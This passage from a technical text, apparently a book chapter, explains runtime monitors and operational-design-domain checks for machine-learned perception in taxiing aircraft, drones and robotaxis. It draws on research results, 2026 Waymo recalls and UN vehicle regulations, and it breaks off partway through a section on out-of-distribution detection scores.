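They applied the method to TaxiNet, with limits of 8 m for the offset and 35 degrees for the heading error. The coarsest version has three position zones (left, centre and right, with the centre extending 2.7 m either side of the line) and three heading zones. The aircraft starts centred and straight. In that state, the monitor accepts every estimate, because no single command can make the aircraft unsafe. Three of the estimates keep it centred and straight:

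- centred and pointing straight
- left of the centre zone and pointing right
- right of the centre zone and pointing left

The controller responds to all three by going straight, so the network could switch between them indefinitely without endangering the aircraft. The estimated position could jump more than 5 m, from the left zone to the right zone, without an alarm. The 2.1 m check would raise one, which would be correct if the monitor is meant to detect perception errors but a false alarm if it is meant to detect unsafe outcomes.

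If the network wrongly places the centred aircraft on the left, pointing straight, the monitor accepts this estimate too. The controller then turns right, and the aircraft ends up in the right zone, pointing right. In that state, the monitor accepts only estimates that produce a left turn. If the network outputs "centred and straight", the monitor aborts the run because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

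The resulting monitors were small:

| Position zones | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the monitor | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The smallest monitor has seven states, one for each true state that the model aircraft can occupy. The aircraft's start is fixed and its movements are deterministic, so the sequence of commands determines where it is. In effect, the monitor simulates the aircraft. Its guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the start and the dynamics that it does not test. If the real aircraft starts 4 m off the line or a crosswind pushes it sideways, the simulated position is wrong and the monitor may accept a dangerous estimate.

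The monitor can also stop the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated how likely a run was to violate the assumption. That probability approached 1 as runs got longer for both versions of the network they tested, though much more slowly for the more accurate one.

The published error rates help explain this. When the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and pointing right, multiplying the rates for position and heading gives a probability of about 26% that the next estimate leads to an unsafe command. In the probabilistic model, an alarm ends the run, with no allowance for the distance a real aircraft would need to brake.

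### Errors in the monitor

A fallback is only as reliable as the monitor that triggers it. ModelPlex proves the monitor's arithmetic correct, but someone still has to implement it as a program. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the chain of proofs to the executable controller and its monitors, and tested the result on robot hardware. The proofs don't establish that the physical environment behaves as modelled, so the monitors check this during operation. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work switched to constructive hybrid games as its foundation to make the approach more robust and extend it to more models.

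Engineers write many monitors directly instead of deriving them from a verified model. Lola is a language for writing such monitors. A Lola specification computes new streams from streams of sensor readings and raises an alarm when a condition becomes true. The German Aerospace Center uses Lola for unmanned aircraft. Tools can translate a specification into code that provably matches it, but this does not prove that the specification itself is correct.

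Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, added two annotations to the specification language. "Assume" states a condition on the inputs, and "assert" states what the monitor's outputs must satisfy when that condition holds. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula involving arithmetic has a solution, searches for inputs that satisfy the assumptions but violate the assertions. The proof works by induction over time, with separate cases for the beginning and end of the data, where earlier or later values are missing. If the tool accepts a specification, its assertions hold whenever its assumptions do, but the tool may also reject a correct specification.

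Dauer and colleagues annotated ten avionics specifications that had passed tests on log files and in simulation, and that their authors considered correct. The tool found errors in four of them, including a division by zero, a missing absolute value and wrong default values. Three cases show how different the faults were:

- A fuel monitor computed the fuel *used* instead of the fuel remaining. With its thresholds, a full tank would have counted as dangerously low and a nearly empty one as fine.
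- A check for a frozen accelerometer compared the last six readings and filled in zeros for those that did not exist yet. If the first real reading was exactly zero, the sensor appeared frozen.
- In a fifth specification, two sensors could each receive a trust score of exactly 50%, and the monitor would then declare both trustworthy. If a switch had to choose one of them, it would have no basis for doing so.

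The frozen-sensor error could easily occur in the taxiing monitor. The jump check needs a previous estimate, which doesn't exist in the first frame. If the engineer fills in 0 m, an aircraft that starts a permitted 3 m from the centreline with an accurate estimate appears to have jumped 3 m. The monitor then falsely reports an assumption violation before the aircraft has moved. Checking an assertion that no alarm occurs while the motion and error bounds hold would expose the mistake before service, provided the solver's search includes the first frame.

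The annotated assumptions can also fail in operation. In the longer journal version, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues translate them into checks that run alongside the monitor. As long as the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees the assertions, so the monitor skips them. After a violation, the monitor evaluates the assertions until the bad input can no longer affect the result. Compared with checking everything in every step, this cut the monitor's computing time in their experiments by up to 64% when no assumption failed, and increased it by up to 34% when every input violated one.

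## Turning the operational design domain into a monitor

The taxiing model has equations for speed and heading but none for daylight, a dry surface or visible markings, so no theorem prover can derive checks for these conditions from it. Engineers either write the checks by hand from a description of the ODD or learn them from data.

### From words to thresholds

A written ODD usually starts from a taxonomy, a structured list of attributes and their permitted values. Working through the list makes it harder to forget a condition. For automated driving, the British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sort the attributes into three groups: scenery (such as road type and markings), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

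Some limits depend on more than one attribute, so checking each attribute separately is not always enough. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the taxonomy from the *ontology*, which describes how attributes depend on one another. Suppose the taxiing network needs more light at higher speeds because of motion blur. The ODD might then allow 5 m/s above 2,000 lux but only 3 m/s at 1,000 lux. A monitor with one limit for speed and another for light would wrongly accept 5 m/s at 1,000 lux.

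Turning "daylight" into a running check takes four decisions. The numbers here are invented:

1. **Quantity.** A light sensor measures illuminance, and the ODD requires at least 1,000 lux.
2. **Margin.** The sensor can be off by 100 lux, so the monitor reports "outside" for any reading below 1,100. It then never misses an exit from the ODD through fading light, but it may raise a false alarm when the true value is 1,050.
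3. **Warning zone.** For readings from 1,100 to 1,400, the monitor reports "near the edge". If the evening light fades by 1 lux per second, this warning comes five minutes before the alarm.
4. **Hysteresis.** The threshold for returning is stricter than the one for leaving. After an "outside" verdict, the reading must stay above 1,200 for 10 s before the verdict changes back. Otherwise, a few thin clouds could switch the aircraft back and forth between steering by camera and braking.

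The warning zone helps only with gradual changes. If the aircraft rolls into a hangar's shadow, the reading may drop from 5,000 to 800 lux within a few frames, leaving only the 4 s delay budget.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its guidance on machine learning in a concept paper. The 2024 version covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, apply it to an air taxi. Several of its objectives concern the ODD:

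- **DA-03:** Define the parameters of the learned component's ODD and trace them to the *operational domain* (OD), which describes the operating conditions of the whole system.
- **EXP-05:** Give the system the ability to monitor whether its inputs are within the specified boundaries, in both range and distribution.
- **EXP-06 and EXP-07:** Give it the same ability for the performance and confidence of its outputs.
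- **EXP-19:** Inform the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act.
- **SRM-01 and SRM-02:** Decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, and if so, provide one.

The word "distribution" in EXP-05 matters because ranges alone do not determine how well a network performs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on the reverse mix, and 90.7% at the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs. Similarly, the taxiing network's error rate could rise at an airport with more dim light, even if every frame stayed within the permitted ranges. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD so engineers can draw representative tests from it.

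These objectives contain no numerical thresholds. Torens and colleagues note that ASTM F3269-21, a standard for switching from a complex function to a safer one, also lets the implementer decide when to switch. That decision is difficult in practice. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), five interviewees reported trouble defining suitable metrics for monitoring learned components.

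### A flight test with mannequins

Torens and colleagues work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Their air taxi must not land while people are on the landing site, and a neural network looks for them in images from a downward-facing camera. A hexacopter stood in for the air taxi. The team based the network's limits on the available training data and engineering judgement:

| Parameter | OD of the aircraft | ODD of the network | Source of the reading |
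|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite position and terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Flight-control sensors |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | Attitude of the aircraft |
| Place | Airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position |

Each parameter has its own sub-monitor. Those for height, speed and camera angle compare the reading with fixed bounds, using RTLola, a successor to the Lola language. The position monitor classifies the position as inside, close to the boundary or outside. Another monitor checks whether the flight stays within a tube around the planned route and times the approach to each waypoint. A separate monitor examines image properties such as brightness. The system uses the network's detections only when the ODD and image monitors both find no violation.

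In October 2022, the team made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. Six of the flights exceeded at least one ODD limit, for example by flying at 80 m or at 15 m/s. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand, which contained 684 objects to detect:

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of objects detected) |
|---|---|---|
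| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separate better conditions from worse ones, but the test provides little evidence of where they should be set. A flight at 80 m does not show whether detection starts to fail at 45 m or 65 m. The comparison also tests all the limits together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Even within the ODD, the network missed 13% of the objects, and missing a person is the dangerous error for a landing. Checking a second frame would cut the miss rate to 1.7% only if errors on successive frames were independent, and, as in taxiing, they rarely are.

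Two of the set-ups show how the sub-monitors can miss a violation. On two flights, the camera pointed 45° forwards or backwards while the hexacopter flew at only 5 m/s. A hexacopter would hardly lean that far at this speed, so the team probably tilted the camera on its mount. If so, a sub-monitor that reads the aircraft's attitude would not have detected the violation. On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the image. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within the ODD, so only a check of the image could have detected the blur.

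The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether an alarm would come early enough for a fallback to work. In the proposed design, a warning light alerts the pilot, and a counter shows how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 s.

### Learning the boundary from simulation

Engineers can also search for the boundary by simulating the system and recording where it fails. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe a method for this and apply it to TaxiNet:

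1. Write a program that generates random situations. Theirs chose times between 6 am and 6 pm, included rain in a third of cases, and started the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline.
2. Simulate the aircraft and check a requirement. It had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline within 10 s and remain there.
3. Keep only signals that the aircraft can observe reliably in service. Time of day and weather qualify, but Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's own output.
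4. Cut each run into short windows and label each window by what happens next. They skipped 5 time steps, then counted the window as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the next 10.
5. Train a classifier to predict the label from the window. They used decision trees, which people can inspect.

Labelling each window by later events makes the monitor predictive. The gap between the window and the labelled steps should be long enough for the fallback to take effect. The taxiing aircraft takes 2 s to brake, so it needs a gap of at least 20 frames.

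The first monitor used 500 simulated runs and received only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting configuration. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. A person writing an ODD would probably not have excluded clear afternoons.

The aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor had no input that described skid marks. After Torfah and colleagues added one, a new monitor switched to the safe controller after 10 time steps on such a patch and switched back once the aircraft had left it. This delay is 1 s, a quarter of the delay budget, if one step is one frame of the invented taxiing aircraft, but it is far too long if one step is a second. A real aircraft would also need a way to detect skid marks, such as a surface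 map or a second camera.

Torfah and colleagues also describe a way to refine a monitor automatically. A program simulates the system with and without the monitor, collects false alarms and misses as counterexamples, and uses them to improve the monitor. This corrects wrong decisions that the monitor makes from its existing inputs, but it cannot add a missing input such as the skid marks.

### What the guarantee covers

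A monitor learned in this way typically has a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. A monitor's error rate is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a random window. In the standard form of the guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the learned monitor's error rate is at most ε above the lowest that any monitor of the chosen type can achieve.

If the learner picks the best of N candidate monitors, (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ) independent samples are enough. For a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 15,300 samples. Each of the 500 TaxiNet runs supplied many windows, but windows from the same run are far from independent. Torfah and colleagues describe how their monitors behave but do not report false-alarm or miss rates.

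A monitor can also have a low R(M) while missing many unsafe outcomes. If only 2% of windows lead to an unsafe outcome, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong just 2% of the time. Torfah and colleagues therefore weighted the training to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

In a follow-up, the same group combined several learned monitors into an ensemble. They derived a bound on the ensemble's error that falls exponentially as the number of monitors grows and linearly as the error of the individual monitors falls. If monitors err independently 10% of the time, a majority vote of three errs 2.8% of the time and a majority vote of five errs 0.9% of the time. But monitors that all learned from a simulator without skid marks will miss the same patches, so adding more of them does not help.

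Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, train a monitor to choose between several learned controllers, or a fail-safe one if it estimates that none is safe enough. For each controller, the monitor estimates the probability of a safety violation from conditions such as weather, time of day and distance to other cars. During training, the learner repeatedly simulates the combination of controller and conditions for which this estimate is most uncertain.

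The guarantee bounds *regret*, which is how much more likely a violation is with the chosen controller than with the best available one, in the conditions where this gap is largest. After T simulations, the bound shrinks in proportion to log(T)/√T, provided a logistic model describes the violation probabilities correctly. Unlike the PAC guarantee, it holds for the worst conditions and not just on average. The system may still be unsafe when regret is low, because the best available controller may also be poor.

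In simulated driving tests, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues used 15 controllers, each trained for narrow conditions, which together covered the test conditions. Without a fail-safe controller, the monitor met the safety requirement in about 30% more runs than averaging the controllers' outputs did. With the fail-safe controller and a tolerance of up to 30% false alarms (unnecessary switches to that controller), the best results met the requirement in 80% of runs for lane keeping and 70% in traffic with pedestrians. When the test conditions went beyond those the controllers had trained for, every method without access to the fail-safe controller broke the requirement in more than half of the runs.

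### Deriving the boundary from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped function αᵢ around it, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The total affinity of a new condition x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

If two nearby anchors each contribute 0.6 and the others are far away, the total α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. Engineers choose how often the monitor may reject a valid condition, say 10% of the time, and use held-out records to set ζ accordingly. That limit holds for future conditions that are statistically similar to those records. Because α falls gradually, engineers can use a second, higher threshold to define a "near the edge" zone.

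Engineers can also supply conditions known to be outside the ODD. The algorithm then narrows the bells around the most influential anchors until α is low at each of these points.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 anchors for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. The true ODD was known in both cases, and more than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside it. But at the threshold for 10% false rejections, the method accepted only 59% of the valid vertical test conditions and 46% of the horizontal ones. Large parts of the ODD were missing from the records, and half of the test conditions were sampled uniformly from slightly more than its full range. The rejection rate in normal service could therefore be much lower, but an aircraft in an unusual yet permitted situation would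 often get a false alarm.

The method handles gaps in the data better than a convex hull, the smallest convex shape around all the points. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data and tested points inside the gap. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them, while the new method wrongly accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% when they gave it the removed records as examples of conditions outside the ODD.

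Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the taxiing aircraft's records include many clear afternoons, the derived ODD includes clear afternoons, even if the network wrongly estimates the aircraft's position on all of them.

### Where the boundaries disagree

The three kinds of monitor can give different verdicts on the same taxiway:

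| Situation | Written ODD | Learned from simulation | Derived from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear afternoon, the aircraft's shadow misleads the network | Inside | Alarm, if the simulator shows shadows realistically | Inside, if the records include such afternoons |
| Long skid marks cover the line | Inside, unless the ODD mentions them | Alarm, if skid marks are among the inputs | Inside, if the records include them or do not describe skid marks |
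| Snow, absent from simulator and records | Outside | Unpredictable | Outside, if snowfall is a recorded parameter |
| Unusually bright but harmless noon | Inside | Probably no alarm | Possibly a false alarm |

The snow row shows a danger of learned monitors. A decision tree classifies every input, even those unlike its training data. The TaxiNet simulations ended at 6 pm, so the tree's output at 10 pm depends on where it happened to split the afternoon data. A written rule that requires daylight would reject night-time inputs regardless of the training data.

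A sensible design therefore uses the written ODD as an outer limit, runs the learned monitor inside it, and brakes if either raises an alarm. This catches both the snow and the shadow, but the vehicle also brakes for both monitors' false alarms. A boundary derived from records could add a third check, on whether engineers have any experience with the current conditions.

The learned part of the monitor also needs maintenance. According to Torfah and colleagues, earlier work had retrained TaxiNet on clear afternoons, which removed the harmful effect of the shadow. A monitor learned from the old network would still stop the aircraft on those afternoons. It might also miss weaknesses introduced by retraining, so engineers would have to rerun the simulations for each version of the network.

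## Can a system tell that it has left its operational design domain?

An ODD monitor compares readings with limits, so it can detect an exit only if the exit changes some reading. An ODD condition is *observable* if violating it changes the system's observations within the delay budget. For the taxiing aircraft, that budget is 40 frames from the start of the violation.

### Two worlds with the same readings

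Suppose the aircraft taxis over dark asphalt under an overcast sky, and the ODD includes this asphalt only when it is dry. A thin film of water would put the aircraft outside the ODD, but in this light the camera images would look the same as on dry asphalt. While the aircraft rolls at constant speed, the wheel-speed sensor and the heading reference would also give the same readings.

A monitor computes its verdict from the observations, so it gives the same verdict in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the dry world, and if it doesn't, it misses the assumption violation in the wet one. This is true however the monitor reaches its verdict, so a larger network or more training data would not help. Background knowledge helps only if it rules out one of the worlds, as a record showing that the taxiway has been dry all week would.

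Raising the alarm at random doesn't help either. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability q, it raises a false alarm in the dry world with probability q and misses the violation in the wet world with probability 1 − q, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

Real readings are noisy, and two worlds rarely produce exactly the same ones. Let α be the probability of a false alarm in the inside world and β the probability of a miss in the outside world, both within the delay budget. The *total variation distance* d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any set of observations. The observations that trigger an alarm form one such set, with probability α inside and 1 − β outside. These probabilities differ by at most d, so

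α + β ≥ 1 − d.

If d is 0.7, a monitor that misses only 5% of violations must raise a false alarm in at least 25% of runs inside the domain. Watching longer can increase d, but the delay budget limits how long. If wet films are rare, a monitor that stays silent will usually be right, but it will miss every wet film that looks like dry asphalt.

The controller also receives identical observations in both worlds, so it issues the same commands in both. The aircraft is therefore safe in both worlds only if those commands are safe in both.

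### How a system learns about each condition

Conditions differ in how information about them reaches the system:

| Source of knowledge | Examples | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Speed, position | The sensor is faulty or uses the wrong unit |
| Inference from other readings | Rain, glare | Something else produces the same readings |
| Action | Grip of the surface | The answer comes only when the system needs the grip |
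| Outside information | Closures, flood warnings | The message is late, missing or wrong |
| A sensor that the condition itself degrades (self-concealing conditions) | Fog, dirt on the lens | The degraded data look normal |

Even direct measurements can be misleading. Hodge and colleagues list a fault in which a temperature module works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. If the module instead used Fahrenheit and the system expected Celsius, the system would treat 30 °F, just below freezing, as a warm 30 °C, and a check for ice would not trigger.

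Inference is also difficult because an unfamiliar image can still be inside the ODD. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a rare European traffic sign may be as unfamiliar to a detector built for Europe as a Chinese sign, although only the Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD.

An aircraft can observe grip only by using it. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² shows that the surface provides at least that much deceleration, but it does not confirm the 2.5 m/s² assumed in the taxiing proof. To confirm that figure, the aircraft would have to brake at 2.5 m/s². Braking that hard for 0.4 s would slow it from 5 to 4 m/s and test about 1.8 m of asphalt, which would already be behind the aircraft when the result was known.

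Self-concealing conditions are dangerous because the monitor may treat missing information as a sign of safety. If fog hides a stopped vehicle, for example, an obstacle detector finds nothing, just as it would on an empty road. One countermeasure is for the monitor to check for something that should be visible, such as a taxiway sign at a surveyed position, and raise an alarm if it is missing from the image. This check can also detect dirt on the lens, or tape like that used in the DLR flight test, if the dirt or tape covers the part of the image where the sign should be.

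### A flood that the car detected

Two recalls in 2026 by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show that an ODD check can fail in very different ways. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it could apply the remedies itself without notifying owners or dealers.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) that the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as slowing but not stopping for a potentially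 untraversable flooded lane on higher-speed roads.

These documents suggest that the car had the relevant warning but did not act on it strongly enough. However, detecting water is easier than judging its depth, since a 10 cm puddle can look much like a 1 m flood. Waymo's filing does not explain how the car estimated depth. If the car could not tell the two apart, it needed a response that was safe for both, such as stopping before the water, because slowing down is enough only for a puddle.

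The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributed the accident to a decision system with no hard-stop condition for water. That explanation fits the defect description, but the filing does not identify a cause in the software.

On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars from driving when and where higher-speed roads were more likely to be flooded. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report on 6 May. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. Later that month, Waymo was still working on further software updates for flooded roads, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

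The interim remedy replaced the depth of the water ahead, which is hard to judge, with proxies that Waymo could check in advance. These proxies were not enough a month later, on 20 May, when more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street. The Next Web reported that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo's monitoring relied partly on such alerts, but the company said it also followed forecasts and live weather conditions, so the missing alert may be only part of the explanation. The press reports do not establish whether the car detected the water.

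The NHTSA documents describe the interim remedy as restrictions on where and when the cars could operate. Waymo had applied these to the whole fleet by 20 April, so they had been in place for a month when the Atlanta car got stuck. This contradicts The Next Web's description of the remedy as a software patch less than two weeks old.

### Roadworks that the cars did not recognise

The other recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could operate on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 2 July, describes two groups of events.

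In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo stated that the cars did not recognise the signs, so detection failed. The closures had been planned in advance, so cars that used an accurate, current list of them would not have needed to read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of freeway closures.

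On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo said its system wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The failure could therefore have been in detection, response or both, so even a perfect construction-zone detector might not have stopped all seven cars.

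Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway operation on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The final remedy addresses both possible causes:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- It reduces speed when the car detects that it *may* be in a construction zone.
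- Operational changes help to identify planned zones in advance, and remote staff can do more if a car enters one.

The third change lets the car become more cautious before it is sure that it is among roadworks. Slowing down makes more sense here than in front of a flood, because a slower car has more time to react to workers and machines. The drawback is that the car may slow unnecessarily in fast traffic.

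### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, including UN Regulation 185. They were expected to take effect in about a month, according to a UN News report republished by Global Issues as *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But an AFP report in The Korea Herald quoted François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, who expected them to take effect in January 2027.

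The legal notice supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It belongs to a 1958 agreement to which the United States, Canada and China are not parties. Those three countries voted to add identical rules to a separate 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

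According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that Regulation 185 relies more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of the regulation's clauses on ODD limits. Foretellix sells testing software, so it has an interest in emphasising these requirements, but the quoted wording is specific. Manufacturers must explain how their test scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the method, metrics and targets they used. They must also describe how they choose scenarios in which the system needs to start a fallback. According to Foretellix's summary, the evidence must include conditions at and beyond the boundaries.

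These clauses concern evidence gathered mostly before approval. They require a manufacturer to test what happens at the edge of the ODD, but the tests do not enable the system to detect an edge it could not detect before. If these clauses applied to the flooded road, for instance, the manufacturer would need to run tests with water of different depths, and might find that the car cannot tell the depths apart. The safety case would then need to include another way to keep the car out of deep water.

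The original version also leaves gaps. The working group's list of subjects for later work, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes remote assistance, connectivity and a taxonomy for describing ODDs. Without a common taxonomy, two manufacturers could both exclude "heavy rain" and mean different amounts of rainfall. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions about what should happen after a fallback, including one triggered by an ODD exit (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

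UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers a much narrower system, automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads with a driver available to take over. It distinguishes *planned* events, such as reaching a motorway exit, from *unplanned* ones, such as roadworks or bad weather. Before a planned event, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, it must ask once it detects the event. This requirement would not have helped in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise the closures.

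Regulation 157 also directly addresses self-concealing conditions. Manufacturers must give the car strategies to detect environmental conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down in poor visibility or handing control back to the driver. This duty is more concrete than Regulation 185's clauses on test coverage, but it applies to a system that can fall back on a human.

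According to UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance (EUR-Lex), an assistance system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver must always remain in control. A driverless car has no driver to compensate when it fails to recognise such conditions.

Waymo's American fleet does not need approval under the 1958 agreement. NHTSA began work in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance whose proposed topics include work zones and remote assistance. The comment period is due to run until July 2027.

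### Remedies and their costs

An engineer can replace an unobservable condition with a stricter one that the system can observe. The taxiing aircraft might stop using its camera for steering from the first drop of rain until 30 minutes after the last. If the surface always dries within 30 minutes, this rule prevents camera steering on rain-wet asphalt without the system having to judge how the surface looks. On a day with six separate showers, the aircraft would be unable to steer by camera for up to three hours in addition to the time it rained, and the surface might already be dry for much of that time. The rule also fails if a puddle lasts longer than 30 minutes or the water came from a cleaning vehicle.

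Outside data can provide what the aircraft's own sensors cannot, but only if they arrive in time. If the airport sends a message only when a taxiway closes, an aircraft that receives nothing cannot tell whether the taxiway is open or the radio link has failed. Regular status messages distinguish the two cases. If the airport sends one every second and the aircraft raises an alarm after 2 s without one, a broken link triggers the fallback within the 4 s budget, but a single radio fault could stop every aircraft at the airport. Stopping many vehicles at once has its own dangers. According to The Next Web, a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars stalled across the city, blocking intersections.

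Remote staff can combine the camera images with information the vehicle does not have, such as a call from a construction crew. If they see only the same images, the indistinguishability argument applies to them too. An operator who takes 10 s to answer would also miss a 4 s budget, so the aircraft would have to brake before requesting help. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UK working paper of October 2026 distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the automated system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes over. The paper also raises the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive.

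A smaller ODD avoids some conditions altogether but reduces service. Waymo's second freeway restriction lasted more than five weeks before freeway operation began to resume. During the May storms, the company also paused its whole service in several cities. The Next Web reported five, while the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also included Nashville. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported that service in Atlanta had resumed and that only one car there had needed recovery, though a handful of others had been held up temporarily.

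Shrinking the ODD works only if the system can recognise the new boundary. Adding "no deep water" to a written ODD does not help if the car cannot judge depth. "No higher-speed roads in flood-prone areas during intense rain" is easier to enforce, because the car can identify the roads and areas from a map and the rain from weather data. But weather data can lag behind the flooding, as happened in Atlanta.

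Engineers can also redesign the system so that the difference between two worlds matters less. The taxiing proof assumes braking at 2.5 m/s², which a wet surface may not allow. Suppose the aircraft can always brake at 1 m/s², wet or dry. Stopping from 5 m/s then takes 12.5 m, of which at most 2.5 m is sideways. That leaves 2.5 m of the 5 m margin for drift before the alarm, so the delay budget falls from 40 frames to 25. The braking calculation then no longer depends on knowing whether the surface is dry, but the perception contract still does, because reflections from a wet surface can cause errors in the network's output.

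## Detecting perception inputs unlike the training data

Water on the taxiway may change the camera image even when no sensor reports it. A monitor can therefore use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which compares each image with the training data and raises an alarm when the image differs too much. This method needs no list of hazards, so the same monitor could in principle react to reflections, a cracked lens or an unusual taxiway surface.

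Nearly all detectors compute a score s(x) from the image x and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A higher score means a less familiar image. Engineers choose the threshold using the scores of held-out images, which come from the training distribution but were not used in training. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute s(x).

### The scores

The simplest scores don't use the network at all. If b(x) is the average brightness of an image, and held-out images have mean brightness m with standard deviation σ, then |b(x) − m|/σ can serve as a score. Another option is the entropy of the grey levels,

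H(x) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of pixels with grey level k. An image whose pixels are spread evenly over 256 levels has an entropy of 8 bits, and one with four equally common levels has 2 bits. Fog narrows the range of levels, so unusually low entropy is a warning sign. Both statistics are quick to compute and easy to interpret, but they ignore where the pixels are. Scrambling all the pixels of a taxiway image would change neither.

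Other scores use the output of a classifier, which computes a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

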